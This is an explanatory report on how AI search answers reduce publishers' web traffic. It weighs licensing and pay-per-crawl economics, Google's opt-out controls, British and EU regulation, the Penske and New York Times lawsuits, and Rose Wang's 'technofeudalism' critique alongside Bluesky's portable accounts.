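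Cloudflare's crawling figures allow an estimate of a fair price per page. In October 2026, Google sent about 2,600 visitors for every 10,000 pages it crawled. At 3 cents a visit, those visitors were worth $78, or about 0.8 cents per page. OpenAI sent about 13 visitors for the same number, worth 39 cents. OpenAI would therefore have to pay nearly 0.8 cents per page to match what publishers get from Google. The true figure is somewhat lower, because Cloudflare misses many visitors from ChatGPT.

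A price per crawl also stays the same however often an AI company uses the copy. If OpenAI copies the garlic article once and uses it in 1,000 answers, the magazine earns less than a cent, compared with about $8 if OpenAI fetches the article for every answer. A company that has to pay for each fetch will store pages and reuse them where it can, so pay-per-inference is closer to what publishers want. But while a publisher can count crawler visits on its own server, it can't see how often a company uses a page, so it would have to rely on the company's count.

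AI companies can also refuse to pay. Digiday pointed out that licensing standards like RSL have no real enforcement and work only if AI companies honour them. Cloudflare and two similar companies, Akamai and Fastly, have since agreed to check crawlers against RSL's terms, according to Veseling, and can block a crawler before it reaches the page. A later version of the standard lets publishers opt out of AI search while still allowing ordinary search results (RSL Collective, 2025). How much publishers can charge depends heavily on whether they can stop AI companies from using their content without paying.

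Payment per crawl doesn't help publishers whose content an AI company can get for free elsewhere. Hundreds of sites explain when to plant garlic. If half of them charge, a crawler can use the other half.

### A lost visit compared with a licensed use

Neither Yahoo nor Google has published what it pays per use, so outsiders cannot make the comparison directly. But they can use the experiment that hid AI Overviews to estimate what the payment would have to be.

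Searches with an Overview produced on average 0.23 fewer clicks to outside sites per search than the same kinds of searches with the Overview hidden. At 3 cents a visit, outside sites therefore lose a combined total of about $6.90 per thousand AI answers. In the example above, publishers got $180,000 for 50 million answers, or $3.60 per thousand, which would replace about half of the lost income.

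Whether a licence covers the loss depends on what share of revenue goes to publishers and how much the AI product earns.

| Publishers' share of revenue | Revenue per thousand answers needed to cover $6.90 |
|---|---|
| 15%, Mather's lower estimate | $46 |
| 20%, the worked division before costs | $34.50 |
| 35%, Mather's upper estimate | $20 |
| 50% | $13.80 |

ProRata, a company that shows advertisements beside AI answers, already gives half of the ad revenue to the publishers whose content contributed to the answers, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026). But half of a small company's revenue won't keep many newsrooms open, and a company as large as Google has little reason to match that rate voluntarily.

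The $6.90 is a rough figure. Some of the lost clicks would have gone to shops and forums, so publishers' share of the loss is smaller. If a search visit brings in 2 cents instead of 3, the total falls to $4.60. But these figures include only advertising, and a lost reader might also have subscribed. A licence fee doesn't replace that reader or give the publisher an email address to write to.

If Scout replaces visits at the same rate as Google's Overviews, its first 3 billion answers cost outside sites about $21 million. Yahoo could publish its licence fee to show that the licence makes up for this cost, or its click-through rate to show that its links do.

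## What publishers can refuse, and what courts and regulators have done

Publishers can charge AI companies for their pages, or insist on links, only if they can stop those companies from using the pages without permission. Most AI companies give publishers some way to refuse, but until June 2026, publishers couldn't keep a page out of Google's AI answers without also damaging its place in ordinary search results. Courts and regulators in several countries are now considering whether Google abused its power.

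### Indexing, training and grounding

A company can train a language model on the gardening magazine's garlic article, use the article to ground an answer about garlic, or index it so that people can find a link to it. Publishers usually want indexing because it brings them readers. Many would like to refuse training and grounding, or charge for them.

| Company and use | How a publisher refuses | What refusing costs |
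|---|---|---|
| Google: indexing | A "noindex" tag on the page | All visits from Google Search |
| Google: grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | A setting in Search Console | Links inside those answers |
| Google: training, and grounding in the Gemini assistant | A rule for "Google-Extended" in robots.txt | Links inside Gemini's answers |
| OpenAI: training | A robots.txt rule for GPTBot | No visits, since training sends none |
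| OpenAI: search in ChatGPT | A robots.txt rule for OAI-SearchBot | Links in ChatGPT's search answers |
| OpenAI: opening a page at a user's request | A robots.txt rule for ChatGPT-User, or a block on the server | Possible visits from those users |

Most publishers would lose little traffic by refusing OpenAI access, because chatbots supply under 1% of their pageviews. Anthropic also uses separate crawlers for training, search and users' requests. But crawlers can ignore robots.txt rules, and refusing access doesn't remove what a model has already learned from a page.

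Google gives publishers less choice about Gemini. A single rule covers both training and the assistant's answers, so a publisher can't appear in those answers while keeping its articles out of training. Google told Britain's competition regulator that separate controls would let publishers "free-ride" by receiving traffic from AI products while withholding the text needed to build them. OpenAI already offers publishers separate controls, so they are evidently workable.

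### Google's shared crawler

Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for both its ordinary results and AI answers. A publisher that blocks Googlebot to stay out of AI Overviews also gives up its Google search traffic. A "nosnippet" tag also kept a page out of Overviews, but it removed the description under the page's ordinary link, as Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* explained.

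People Inc. blocks every crawler by default except Google's, its chief executive, Neil Vogel, told The Rebooting. Mike Reed of USA TODAY Co. said his company would soon be in a position where "we have to block Google as well". He hopes to find enough readers elsewhere within a year to leave Google's search results altogether. (His company is also suing Google, but over advertising technology.)

Leaving Google would cost most publishers far more than AI answers do. In the earlier example, a site earned $300,000 a month and got 40% of its visits from search. AI Overviews cost it about $20,400 a month. If all its search visits came from Google, blocking Googlebot would cost it the remaining $99,600 of its search income, nearly five times as much. Even a site that got only 12% of its visits from Google would lose $36,000 a month, more than its monthly surplus.

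Reed's threat becomes more believable as Google sends his company fewer readers, because he has less to lose. But blocking Google wouldn't bring back many of the readers who now settle for an AI answer, since Google can usually find the same national news elsewhere.

### Google's new opt-out

In June 2026, Google began testing a Search Console setting that removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, but not from ordinary results. Google promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the setting as a ranking signal elsewhere in search. It also warned that sites that opt out will get no visits from its AI features.

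Sites stay in Google's AI Overviews unless their owners change a setting, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Google first offered the setting to some British sites, and a few American owners saw it in July.

A publisher that opts out alone gains very little. An AI Overview typically cites about eight pages, so if the gardening magazine withdraws, Google can still write the garlic answer from the other seven. The Overview still appears above the magazine's ordinary link and takes about as many clicks from it as before. The magazine also loses its link inside the Overview, though few people click those links.

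The magazine could recover visits if nearly every garlic site opted out and Google stopped showing an Overview, but Google's model might still generate an answer from its training alone. A newspaper with an exclusive story has more power, at least until other sites repeat it.

News publishers that opt out may also lose places in Top Stories, a row of news articles that Google often shows and sometimes puts inside an AI Overview. NewzDash found the row inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of the American trending-news results that included Top Stories, Search Engine Journal reported. NewzDash's founder, John Shehata, thinks a publisher that opts out will probably disappear from the rows inside AI Overviews, but Google hasn't confirmed this.

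Publishers couldn't easily weigh these drawbacks when the setting appeared, because Google's new report on its AI features showed how often a site's pages appeared in them but not how many people clicked. Rahul Jain, who runs a company called Noble, argued that opting out would hurt most publishers more than it helped. Noble sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, but he may well be right about a publisher acting alone.

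### Britain's rules for Google

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, has gone furthest in forcing Google to offer publishers a choice. In October 2025, it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. This status is for companies with lasting power in a digital market, and it lets the CMA set rules for their conduct. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (3 June 2026) explains its final decision.

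Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its AI features in search and its other AI products. This covers grounding and training, including fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular task). Google must not rank a site lower in ordinary results for refusing, and the CMA added a provision against retaliation in other countries. Google must also credit its sources clearly and give publishers figures on how readers engage with their material.

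Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages. The gardening magazine could then withhold its garlic guide, which an Overview can easily replace, and still allow the articles that benefit from being cited. The rules protect publishers anywhere, but only for answers shown to people in Britain.

Google objected that page-by-page controls would force it to crawl sites constantly, which would burden both Google and publishers. The CMA found no evidence of this, and pointed out that Google already offers similar controls for other purposes. Google also argued that letting publishers refuse fine-tuning could make it worse at judging how relevant their pages were. The CMA thought Google could limit that risk.

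Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, which Google called an extreme structural remedy. The CMA concluded that separate crawlers would be about as effective as better controls but more expensive. Google could still pass pages between its systems, so someone would have to check its compliance either way. DMG Media and the Guardian's owner said another crawler would add little load to their own servers, but the CMA replied that small costs add up across all the sites Google indexes.

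The rules have large gaps. Google may still use withheld articles that it finds in open-source datasets, though it can't pay another company to copy them from the publisher's site. The rules don't bind OpenAI or any other AI company, or require Google to pay publishers. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, two competition researchers, told the CMA that an opt-out would be ineffective and proposed compulsory licensing instead. They argued that EU copyright law already let publishers refuse or demand a fee, but that Google's bargaining power had undermined that right.

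The CMA expects the controls to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations, and says it will bring forward further measures "if needed". A publisher that gains nothing by opting out alone has little leverage to demand money, so getting paid will probably require further rules or publishers acting together.

### The European Commission's inquiry

In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Google had broken competition law by using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025) reported that regulators were concerned that Google neither paid publishers nor let them opt out. The Commission is also examining whether Google's access to this content puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*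 (2025).

Google responded that the inquiry risked stifling innovation in a highly competitive market. Its new opt-out gives the company a better defence, at least against the complaint that publishers have no choice. The Commission has since asked publishers whether the opt-out is useful and set a reply deadline of 28 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*).

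French publishers are also pressing for money. Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July, and within three weeks a press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for the content the overviews use (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In late October, five French publisher groups gave the Commission further evidence, according to Rijo (2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

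The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. But the inquiry has no legal deadline, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission to investigate Google's AI practices*, so a publisher with only a few months of savings can't count on a decision in time.

### American antitrust suits

Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025, making much the same argument as Lanzone. According to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain*, Penske says Google broke an exchange that had allowed the open internet to exist. Antitrust law doesn't enforce unwritten bargains, though, so Penske has to show that Google used monopoly power unlawfully.

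Penske's main claim is coercive reciprocal dealing, which means making one transaction conditional on another. It alleges that publishers need Google's search traffic and must also supply material for AI answers to get it. Penske also accuses Google of protecting its search monopoly and of unlawful tying, in which a company uses its power over one product to force people to take another.

Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. It describes its conduct as a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske's preferred terms, according to Law360's *Penske Media Corporation et al v. Google LLC et al*. American law generally lets even a monopolist choose its business partners and terms, with limited exceptions. Google also argues that AI Overviews are a lawful product improvement and that it hasn't coerced anyone, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid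 to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026).

Law360 had listed no ruling on Google's request by May 2026. But in March the same judge, Amit Mehta, dismissed a similar suit by the owners of local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi. He found that the owners lacked standing (the legal right to bring the claim) and hadn't plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news (Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026)).

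Penske may do better because its case relies on Google's power in search, where Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The case could still fail if he decides that publishers aren't entitled to sue over that monopoly, or that Google merely set terms Penske disliked. Google's new opt-out weakens any claim about future coercion, but it doesn't undo earlier losses. It may also help Penske argue that Google could have offered publishers a choice from the start.

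### The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The companies' main defence is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the original's market. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

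The Times argues that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its articles on a huge scale to build commercial substitutes for them, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI replies that copyright doesn't protect the facts in news reports, and cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers don't replace the Times's work. Microsoft says much the same about Copilot.

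OpenAI also relies on two California rulings from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which found that training language models on books was fair use. The Times responds that the authors who sued in those cases hadn't shown that AI outputs competed with their books. It wants the New York court to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above it, rather than trial judges in another state.

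OpenAI and the Times can both cite *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 Second Circuit ruling that allowed Google to copy millions of books for a search tool. OpenAI can argue that the ruling shows copying entire works on a vast scale can be fair if the purpose is new. The Times can point out that Google's tool showed only short snippets, which the court approved partly because they couldn't effectively replace the books. An AI answer can leave a reader with no reason to open the article.

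But the same ruling is a serious problem for publishers. The judges imagined a student who wanted to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, found the year in a snippet and no longer needed the book. The author might lose a sale, they reasoned, but copyright doesn't protect the year. Someone who learns from ChatGPT how a council voted is in a similar position. Copyright law may therefore give publishers no remedy for many of the lost visits Lanzone is worried about.

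The Times's argument is therefore strongest where answers reproduce its articles' wording or condense their selection and structure. The unsealed message in which the head of ChatGPT called AI products "largely substitutive" supports the claim that publishers lose readers, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT took anything copyright protects. OpenAI's best argument is that a model learns patterns from text to do thousands of other things, most of them unrelated to newspapers.

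The publishers and OpenAI filed their main arguments on 4 September 2026, and Judge Sidney Stein could send all or part of the case to trial in 2027. He has dismissed some of the Times's claims. OpenAI says the publishers withdrew a study in October after the company complained that their lawyers hadn't disclosed funding it. In late November, OpenAI's running list of court documents still included no fair-use ruling in the case.

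### The Justice Department's filing

On 1 September, the American government sided with OpenAI in the New York Times copyright case. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training language models on copyrighted text is transformative. Judge Stein doesn't have to follow the brief. It appears to be the government's first in the lawsuits over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

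The department argued that a ruling against OpenAI would harm national security and slow innovation. It also claimed that only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, and that most of the money would go to big, established publishers. Affordability is a reasonable concern for small AI developers, but OpenAI is not small. A collective licence with fees based on revenue, like the one Yahoo took, would also let small AI companies pay less.

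IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reported that the department also called the reasoning on market harm in *Kadrey* "deeply flawed". Although Meta won that case, the judge warned that AI companies would often lose if authors could prove that models were flooding the market with competing works. If Stein agrees with the department, the Times will lose one of its most promising arguments about training.

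The filing's limits matter more for AI search. The Department of Justice defended training but accepted that some outputs may not be transformative, such as those that reconstruct an original work. It also noted that publishers can sell access to live or paywalled material whether or not training is fair use. Stein could therefore rule that all of OpenAI's training is fair use without deciding whether ChatGPT may fetch and summarise a newly published article.

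The US Copyright Office has been more sympathetic to publishers on that question. In a May 2025 report, it judged grounding less likely to be transformative when a system used it to summarise news articles instead of linking to them. That view doesn't bind Stein either, but it is closer to Lanzone's complaint than anything in the dispute over training.

### SPUR

Publishers can also try to negotiate together. In February 2026, the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph launched SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition. Its members want fair payment and common standards for licensing deals with AI companies. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that more than 40 organisations joined in October, including The New York Times, The Atlantic and The Economist.

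Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, an executive at the Times, said she wanted standards "not unilaterally set by tech platforms". Common terms could reduce the cost of negotiating and make it harder for AI companies to play publishers off against one another. They could also define what a licence covers, so that a publisher doesn't accidentally sell training rights along with permission to use its articles in answers.

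But standards alone don't stop a member from accepting a low offer. OpenAI already has around 20 agreements with publishers and faces about as many lawsuits, Tobitt reported. SPUR would have far more power if its members agreed to withhold their work until AI companies paid, but competitors who jointly refuse to sell risk breaking competition law.

### Bills for scraping

Some British publishers plan to charge AI companies that copy their articles without asking. By June 2026, 31 websites had added "Search-Only Contracts" to their terms and conditions, with support from a campaign group, the Movement for an Open Web. Ponsford (2026) reported in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* that the terms forbid AI companies to copy and reuse articles, and typically set a charge of £500 per article.

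Suppose the gardening magazine thinks a chatbot has used its garlic guide. It questions the chatbot for evidence, then sends an invoice to the company behind it. If the company doesn't pay, the magazine can file a claim online for about £50 and argue its case in a county court without a lawyer. If it wins and the company still doesn't pay, it can send bailiffs to the company's British offices.

The magazine may have trouble proving its claim. A chatbot that recommends planting garlic in autumn could have got that advice from hundreds of other sites, so the magazine would need evidence such as an unusual phrase or a server record of the company's crawler. The company could also deny that it agreed to the terms through its crawler. And if a judge treats the £500 as a penalty for breaking a contract, the magazine would have to show that the sum isn't out of all proportion to its legitimate interests.

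That could be difficult, since £500 is roughly 80,000 times the 0.8 cents a page that would match the value of visitors from Google. The small-claims limit in England and Wales is £10,000, enough for only 20 articles at £500 each, and a win for one publisher wouldn't bind the judge in the next case. Many claims could still be a nuisance for AI companies, because answering one properly may cost more than £500. If a company doesn't respond in time, the court can rule for the publisher without deciding whether the contract was valid.

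## Rose Wang's charge that large platforms act as feudal lords

Rose Wang of Bluesky, who shared the Paley panel with Lanzone, objects to a few companies owning the places where people meet and read online, and she wants to make those places easy to leave. Her objection is more basic than those behind licences, opt-outs and lawsuits, which are all ways to get better terms from Google and the AI companies.

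### Wang's argument

The charge of "technofeudalism" that Abu-Fadel reported from the Paley summit wasn't Wang's first use of the comparison. "The way the world is online is very feudal," she said at the SXSW London festival in June, according to City AM's *Bluesky bets on the end of X and Meta’s social media grip*. Put together, her remarks at the two events make this argument:

1. A few companies own the main places where people spend time online, and decide what they see there.
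2. Creators and developers supply much of what attracts people, but the platforms keep most of the money.
3. Creators and developers stay because they would lose their audience if they left.
4. If people controlled their own identities and data, they could leave, and the platforms would have to treat them better.
5. Until then, companies that support an open internet should help one another by sending traffic.

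Wang didn't spell out the third step, but the fourth makes little sense without it.

In June, Wang spoke mostly about social networks. She blamed their problems on a business model of "dollars for eyeballs", and wanted most of the money from users and advertisers to go to the people who create what users come for. She also compared each platform's moderation to "one court system" that applies a single set of rules to the whole world, We Are Resonate reported. By October, she was also criticizing the heads of AI companies, though she had already called Facebook and Twitter "basically AI companies" in June.

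### What "monarchists" could mean

Wang called Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei "monarchists", which literally means people who want a king. That literal reading is hard to defend, because all three men have publicly argued against concentrated power. Anti-democratic ideas do circulate in Silicon Valley, though, and *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with the writer of a bestselling book about them.

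Wang more likely meant that one person shouldn't rule a platform. In March 2025, Jay Graber, then Bluesky's chief executive, wore a shirt calling for a world without Caesars, in reply to a shirt of Zuckerberg's that put his own name into the Latin for "either Caesar or nothing". Wang explained that "there shouldn't be just one person making all the decisions", according to The Star's *Bluesky wants 'a world without Caesars' for social media* (2025).

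In that sense, the label fits Zuckerberg best. He holds most of the votes at Meta through special shares, so other shareholders can't remove him. OpenAI's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. Anthropic gave a separate trust the power to choose most of its directors.

"Oligarchs" might be a better word for a few rival rulers. Cohen, in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, uses it for the very rich men who dominate the biggest technology platforms. She traces their power partly to corporate governance and partly to how much everyone else depends on their services. Like Wang, UN Secretary-General António Guterres is worried about this. In September, he warned of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a handful of companies and individuals, Hendrix (2026) reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*.

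### What the three men have said about power

Zuckerberg's most detailed statement is Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be dangerous if only a few people controlled it, and that giving everyone access is the best protection. He acknowledges that Meta is "a founder-controlled company" but says its independent directors will get the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

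Part of the essay had appeared in The Wall Street Journal in July. Reece (2026) called it ironic that Meta had itself concentrated so much power on the web. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, described Zuckerberg's offer as "a terminal to the king's computer", because people would use the AI while Meta kept control of it. He also thought Zuckerberg had left out other options, such as independent audits and liability for harm.

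For publishers, the most important passage concerns training data. Zuckerberg wants fewer restrictions on it, and defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". By that principle, an AI company could train on any article it can open. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* noted that looser rules would help Meta in lawsuits brought by people whose work it used, and that the essay's other proposals also suit Meta's business. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

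In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that people should hold power over AI "in a decentralized way", and that AI companies shouldn't make the key decisions alone. But The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* observed that he offers people access to AI rather than a choice among many competing providers. People with access alone still depend on the company that provides it, as tenants depend on a landlord.

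In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei listed AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one. He thought these companies deserved close scrutiny, and suggested that powerful AI might make democracy the only acceptable form of government. Fortune (2026) quoted him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

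These statements are good evidence that the three men are not literally monarchists, but weaker evidence against Wang's broader complaint, because a company can give billions of people access to its product and still decide the terms.

### Rent and profit

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, is the best-known advocate of the technofeudalism thesis. "Profit drives capitalism, rent drove feudalism," he told WIRED (2024).

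Suppose a company makes a garlic press for $12 and sells it on Amazon for $20. If Amazon takes $3 of that, the company has $5 left as profit. A rival with a better or cheaper press could take away that profit. But the rival would probably sell on Amazon too, so Amazon would still get its $3. Varoufakis calls this kind of payment "cloud rent". Globeistan's *The age of cloud capital*, an extract from his book, defines it as rent paid for access to platforms and to the cloud more broadly.

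His second claim is that platforms have replaced markets. Varoufakis (2023) asks readers to imagine a town where a man called Jeff owns every building. Jeff's algorithm decides what the shops can sell, takes a cut of every sale and shows each visitor a different view of the town. Varoufakis thinks the town isn't a market at all, because buyers can't talk to one another and organise a boycott, as they could in an ordinary monopolised market. He compares the sellers to vassals, who gave a feudal lord some of their produce in return for permission to farm part of his land.

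In the preface to his book *Technofeudalism*, Varoufakis says markets and profits are still everywhere but "just aren't running the show any more". Varoufakis (2021) also argued that money created by central banks, rather than private profit, now powers the world economy. Wang's version of the theory doesn't depend on this claim about central banks.

### The case for calling it capitalism

The writer Evgeny Morozov made one of the main cases against the idea in a 2022 essay for New Left Review, arguing that the big technology companies behave like capitalists because they invest heavily, compete with one another and produce things to sell. Capitalists have also often gained wealth through force and political privilege. On this view, a company that does the same is still capitalist, and "technofeudalism" is a dramatic name for monopoly power.

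Monopoly can also explain why businesses depend on companies that don't own them. Critical Takes' *Knowledge predators* (2026) reviews a book in which Cecilia Rikap argues that Microsoft, Google and Amazon use their concentrated knowledge and money to control "ecosystems" of smaller organisations. The three companies still do this for profit.

Moscrop (2024) quotes Varoufakis's reply that Henry Ford and the robber barons wanted monopolies so that they could sell their own products, whereas platform owners "don't even care about producing anything". That may describe Amazon's marketplace, where other companies make many of the goods, but it describes Google poorly. Google makes most of its money by selling advertising, and its parent company spent around $90 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025.

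### A publisher that depends on Google

The gardening magazine depends on Google much as a vassal depends on a lord, because Google decides where it appears in search results and can change that overnight. Even large publishers feel trapped. Neil Vogel of People Inc. said, "We can't actually block Google," according to Axios' *AI is the biggest threat to media — and the biggest buyer* (2026). But a monopoly would produce the same dependence, so the dependence doesn't show which theory is right.

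The payments fit Varoufakis's theory less well. Hollier quotes his description of "vassal capitalists", who rely on sites such as Amazon and eBay to sell their goods. The magazine doesn't sell its articles through Google, and Google charges it nothing for an ordinary link. The closest thing to rent is the share of advertising revenue Google keeps when it places ads on the magazine's pages.

AI search reduces that rent. If the gardener reads an AI Overview and never visits the magazine, Google loses its share of the magazine's ad revenue from that visit and has to earn its money on its own page. A lord who lived on rent would want his tenants to keep farming. Google is behaving more like a wholesaler that opens its own shop and takes business from the retailers it supplies.

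Battelle compares Google's use of the web to enclosure rather than feudalism. He wrote in July that Google had stopped treating the web as a destination and now used it as "raw material". In English history, enclosure meant fencing off land that villagers had used in common, and many historians link it to the rise of capitalist farming. His comparison therefore fits Morozov's argument better than Varoufakis's.

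The feudal comparison is also hard to reconcile with competition, because it implies that users can't leave. By Lanzone's account, Google copied ChatGPT's style of answer because it feared losing users.

Varoufakis's point about the missing market is stronger. The magazine and Google never bargained over a price, and the magazine can't see how Google ranks it for each reader. But publishers can organise, unlike the shoppers in Jeff's town. Thousands of publishers have joined a collective licence, and Britain's competition regulator has forced Google to give publishers more control.

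Monopoly power therefore explains the magazine's position better than feudalism does, but ending the monopoly might not save the magazine. Five competing AI search companies could all answer the garlic question without sending anyone to it. Monopoly law also may not apply to every large platform. A US judge ruled that Meta didn't hold a monopoly in the market in question, though the government has appealed. City AM reported that Wang sees the problem as broader than monopoly law.

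### How Bluesky lets people leave

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a set of public rules for storing and exchanging social media posts. On X, the company that owns the app also stores the accounts, so someone who leaves loses their followers. The AT Protocol lets one organisation run the app and another store the accounts.

Each account has a permanent identifier, a long string of characters that most users never see. It also has a readable name, which can be a web address the user owns. The gardening magazine could use its own website's address, and readers would know that the account was genuine. To move to another company's server, the magazine would follow these steps:

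1. It opens an account on the new server with the same permanent identifier.
2. It copies over its posts, its likes, its images and the list of accounts it follows.
3. It updates a shared directory so that the identifier points to the new server, and approves the change with a cryptographic key.
4. It closes the old account.

The magazine keeps its followers because their accounts are linked to its permanent identifier. This is a bit like keeping a phone number when changing phone companies. Reader Supported News' *Bluesky’s Quest to Build Nontoxic Social Media* describes this as a way to move power from corporations to users, who can take their followers and old posts to another site or build one themselves.

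In practice, Bluesky still runs most of the important parts.

| Part | What it does | Who runs it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Data server | Stores an account's posts, likes and follows | Bluesky for the great majority of accounts, though anyone can run one |
| Directory | Records which server holds each account | Bluesky built it, and said in 2025 that an independent body would take it over |
| Relay | Combines updates from all the servers into one stream | Mainly Bluesky, with some independent relays |
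| Index | Assembles conversations, counts likes and supplies feeds to apps | Bluesky for its own app, with a few alternatives |
| Apps and feeds | Show posts to people | Many developers, but most people use Bluesky's app |

Bluesky's servers normally hold the key in the third step for the user. This is convenient, but someone who hasn't set up a separate recovery key could have trouble leaving if Bluesky refused to help or suddenly shut down. Bluesky's app can also hide an account that has moved elsewhere, and most of that account's followers would then stop seeing it.

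Few Bluesky users have used their right to leave, but it can still restrain the company because a rival could copy the public posts and invite people over. In London, Wang gave the example of Skylight, a video app by two developers, which had content at launch because it could show videos that Bluesky users had already posted. City AM counted about 6,000 projects on the network.

### Bluesky's size and interests

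Bluesky had about 24 million users a few weeks after the November 2024 American election, according to Safian, and nearly 33 million by March 2025, according to EMEA Tribune's *At SXSW, Bluesky CEO Jay Graber pokes fun at Mark Zuckerberg*. By June 2026 it had 44 million, so its growth had slowed from over two million users a month to about 700,000. Meta's apps had 3.35 billion daily users in early 2025. Even if every Bluesky user opened the app each day, Bluesky's audience would be little more than 1% of that.

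Bluesky changed chief executives in 2026. Platformer's *Bluesky changes course* described what Graber, the outgoing chief executive, had built as "impressive but stagnant" and asked whether her successor could restart its growth.

The company is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but it has venture capital investors who will expect a return. In January 2025, a report suggested that a new funding round could value it at $700 million. Meyer (2025) wrote that many users were nervous about those investors, and that a campaign had formed to protect the underlying technology from billionaires. Semafor's *How Bluesky earned its reputation* (2026) reported that Bluesky had no settled way of making money by April 2026.

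Wang's argument is therefore also a sales pitch for Bluesky, much as Lanzone's is for Scout. If people come to see Meta and X as feudal estates, Bluesky gains users, and if open companies send one another traffic, Bluesky gets some of it. But by making it easy to leave, Bluesky has given up one of the surest ways to keep users while it looks for a business model, and its investors could one day press it to reverse course.

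### Whether open networks would help publishers

Wang told Semafor that many platforms push posts with links further down their feeds, and that journalists joined Bluesky because other networks were limiting their reach. Bluesky's main feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, so a post that links to an article isn't penalised. If Bluesky changed that, a publisher's followers could switch to another app and see the same posts, an option that wasn't available to publishers that lost their Facebook traffic.

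In November 2024, Matt Karolian of The Boston Globe said that the newspaper was getting about three times as many visits from Bluesky as from Threads, Meta's rival to X, and more new subscribers. But he didn't give the number of visits, and Bluesky was then growing at its fastest.

Bluesky is also too small to replace what publishers have lost from search. If each of its 44 million users opened one article a week, that would add about 0.6% to the 7.19 billion weekly pageviews in Chartbeat's network. Every Bluesky user, including those who signed up and never came back, would have to open about 15 articles a week to supply 9% of those pageviews, the share that search lost in North America in a year.

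People also use the two services differently. Someone who wants to know when to plant garlic is more likely to ask a search engine or chatbot than to look for the answer in a social feed. Bluesky could help the magazine keep readers who already like it, which matters for subscriptions, but it would bring in fewer new readers looking for answers.

**Copying by AI companies.** Posts on Bluesky are public, and a relay provides them in one continuous stream, so an AI company can copy them more easily than web pages. In November 2024, an employee of the AI company Hugging Face published a dataset of a million Bluesky posts for machine learning research, then removed it after users objected. Bluesky has since proposed a way for users to signal whether AI companies may use their posts, but companies could ignore it, as they can robots.txt.

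City AM reported that Bluesky is expanding into longer writing through a project called Standard.site. Posting a headline with a link reveals little of an article, but a publisher that put whole articles on the open network would lose the option of blocking crawlers at its own server.

Some supporters of an open internet don't see copying as a problem. In June, Techdirt published an argument that automated copying of public pages is a central benefit of a free internet, and that publishers are putting it at risk by blocking bots. Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, who sits on Bluesky's board, has argued there that AI tools could help users take back control from the big platforms. Some of Wang's allies may therefore oppose a publisher that wants to charge AI companies for its work.

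### Where Wang and Lanzone differ

Lanzone said in March that publishers "deserve" traffic from AI search, according to Search Engine Land's *Yahoo CEO*. His remedy relies on search companies behaving better and leaves them in charge of how much traffic they send. Wang wants users to be able to leave, so that they don't have to rely on a powerful company's good behaviour.

Her remedy suits social networks better than search. People stay on a social network because their friends and followers are there, and moving an account solves much of that problem. People can already switch from Google to another search engine without losing followers. Most stay because Google is the default on their devices or because they like its answers.

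The right to leave also belongs to readers, while publishers are the ones losing money. A gardener who is happy with an AI answer about garlic has no reason to switch, even if the magazine that supplied the information is going out of business. A right to leave would help publishers only if readers cared where their answers came from, or if the answers got noticeably worse.

Yahoo also fits awkwardly into Wang's picture because it is both a small landlord and a tenant. It aggregates other publishers' work, and Scout depends on Claude, which is made by the company Amodei runs.

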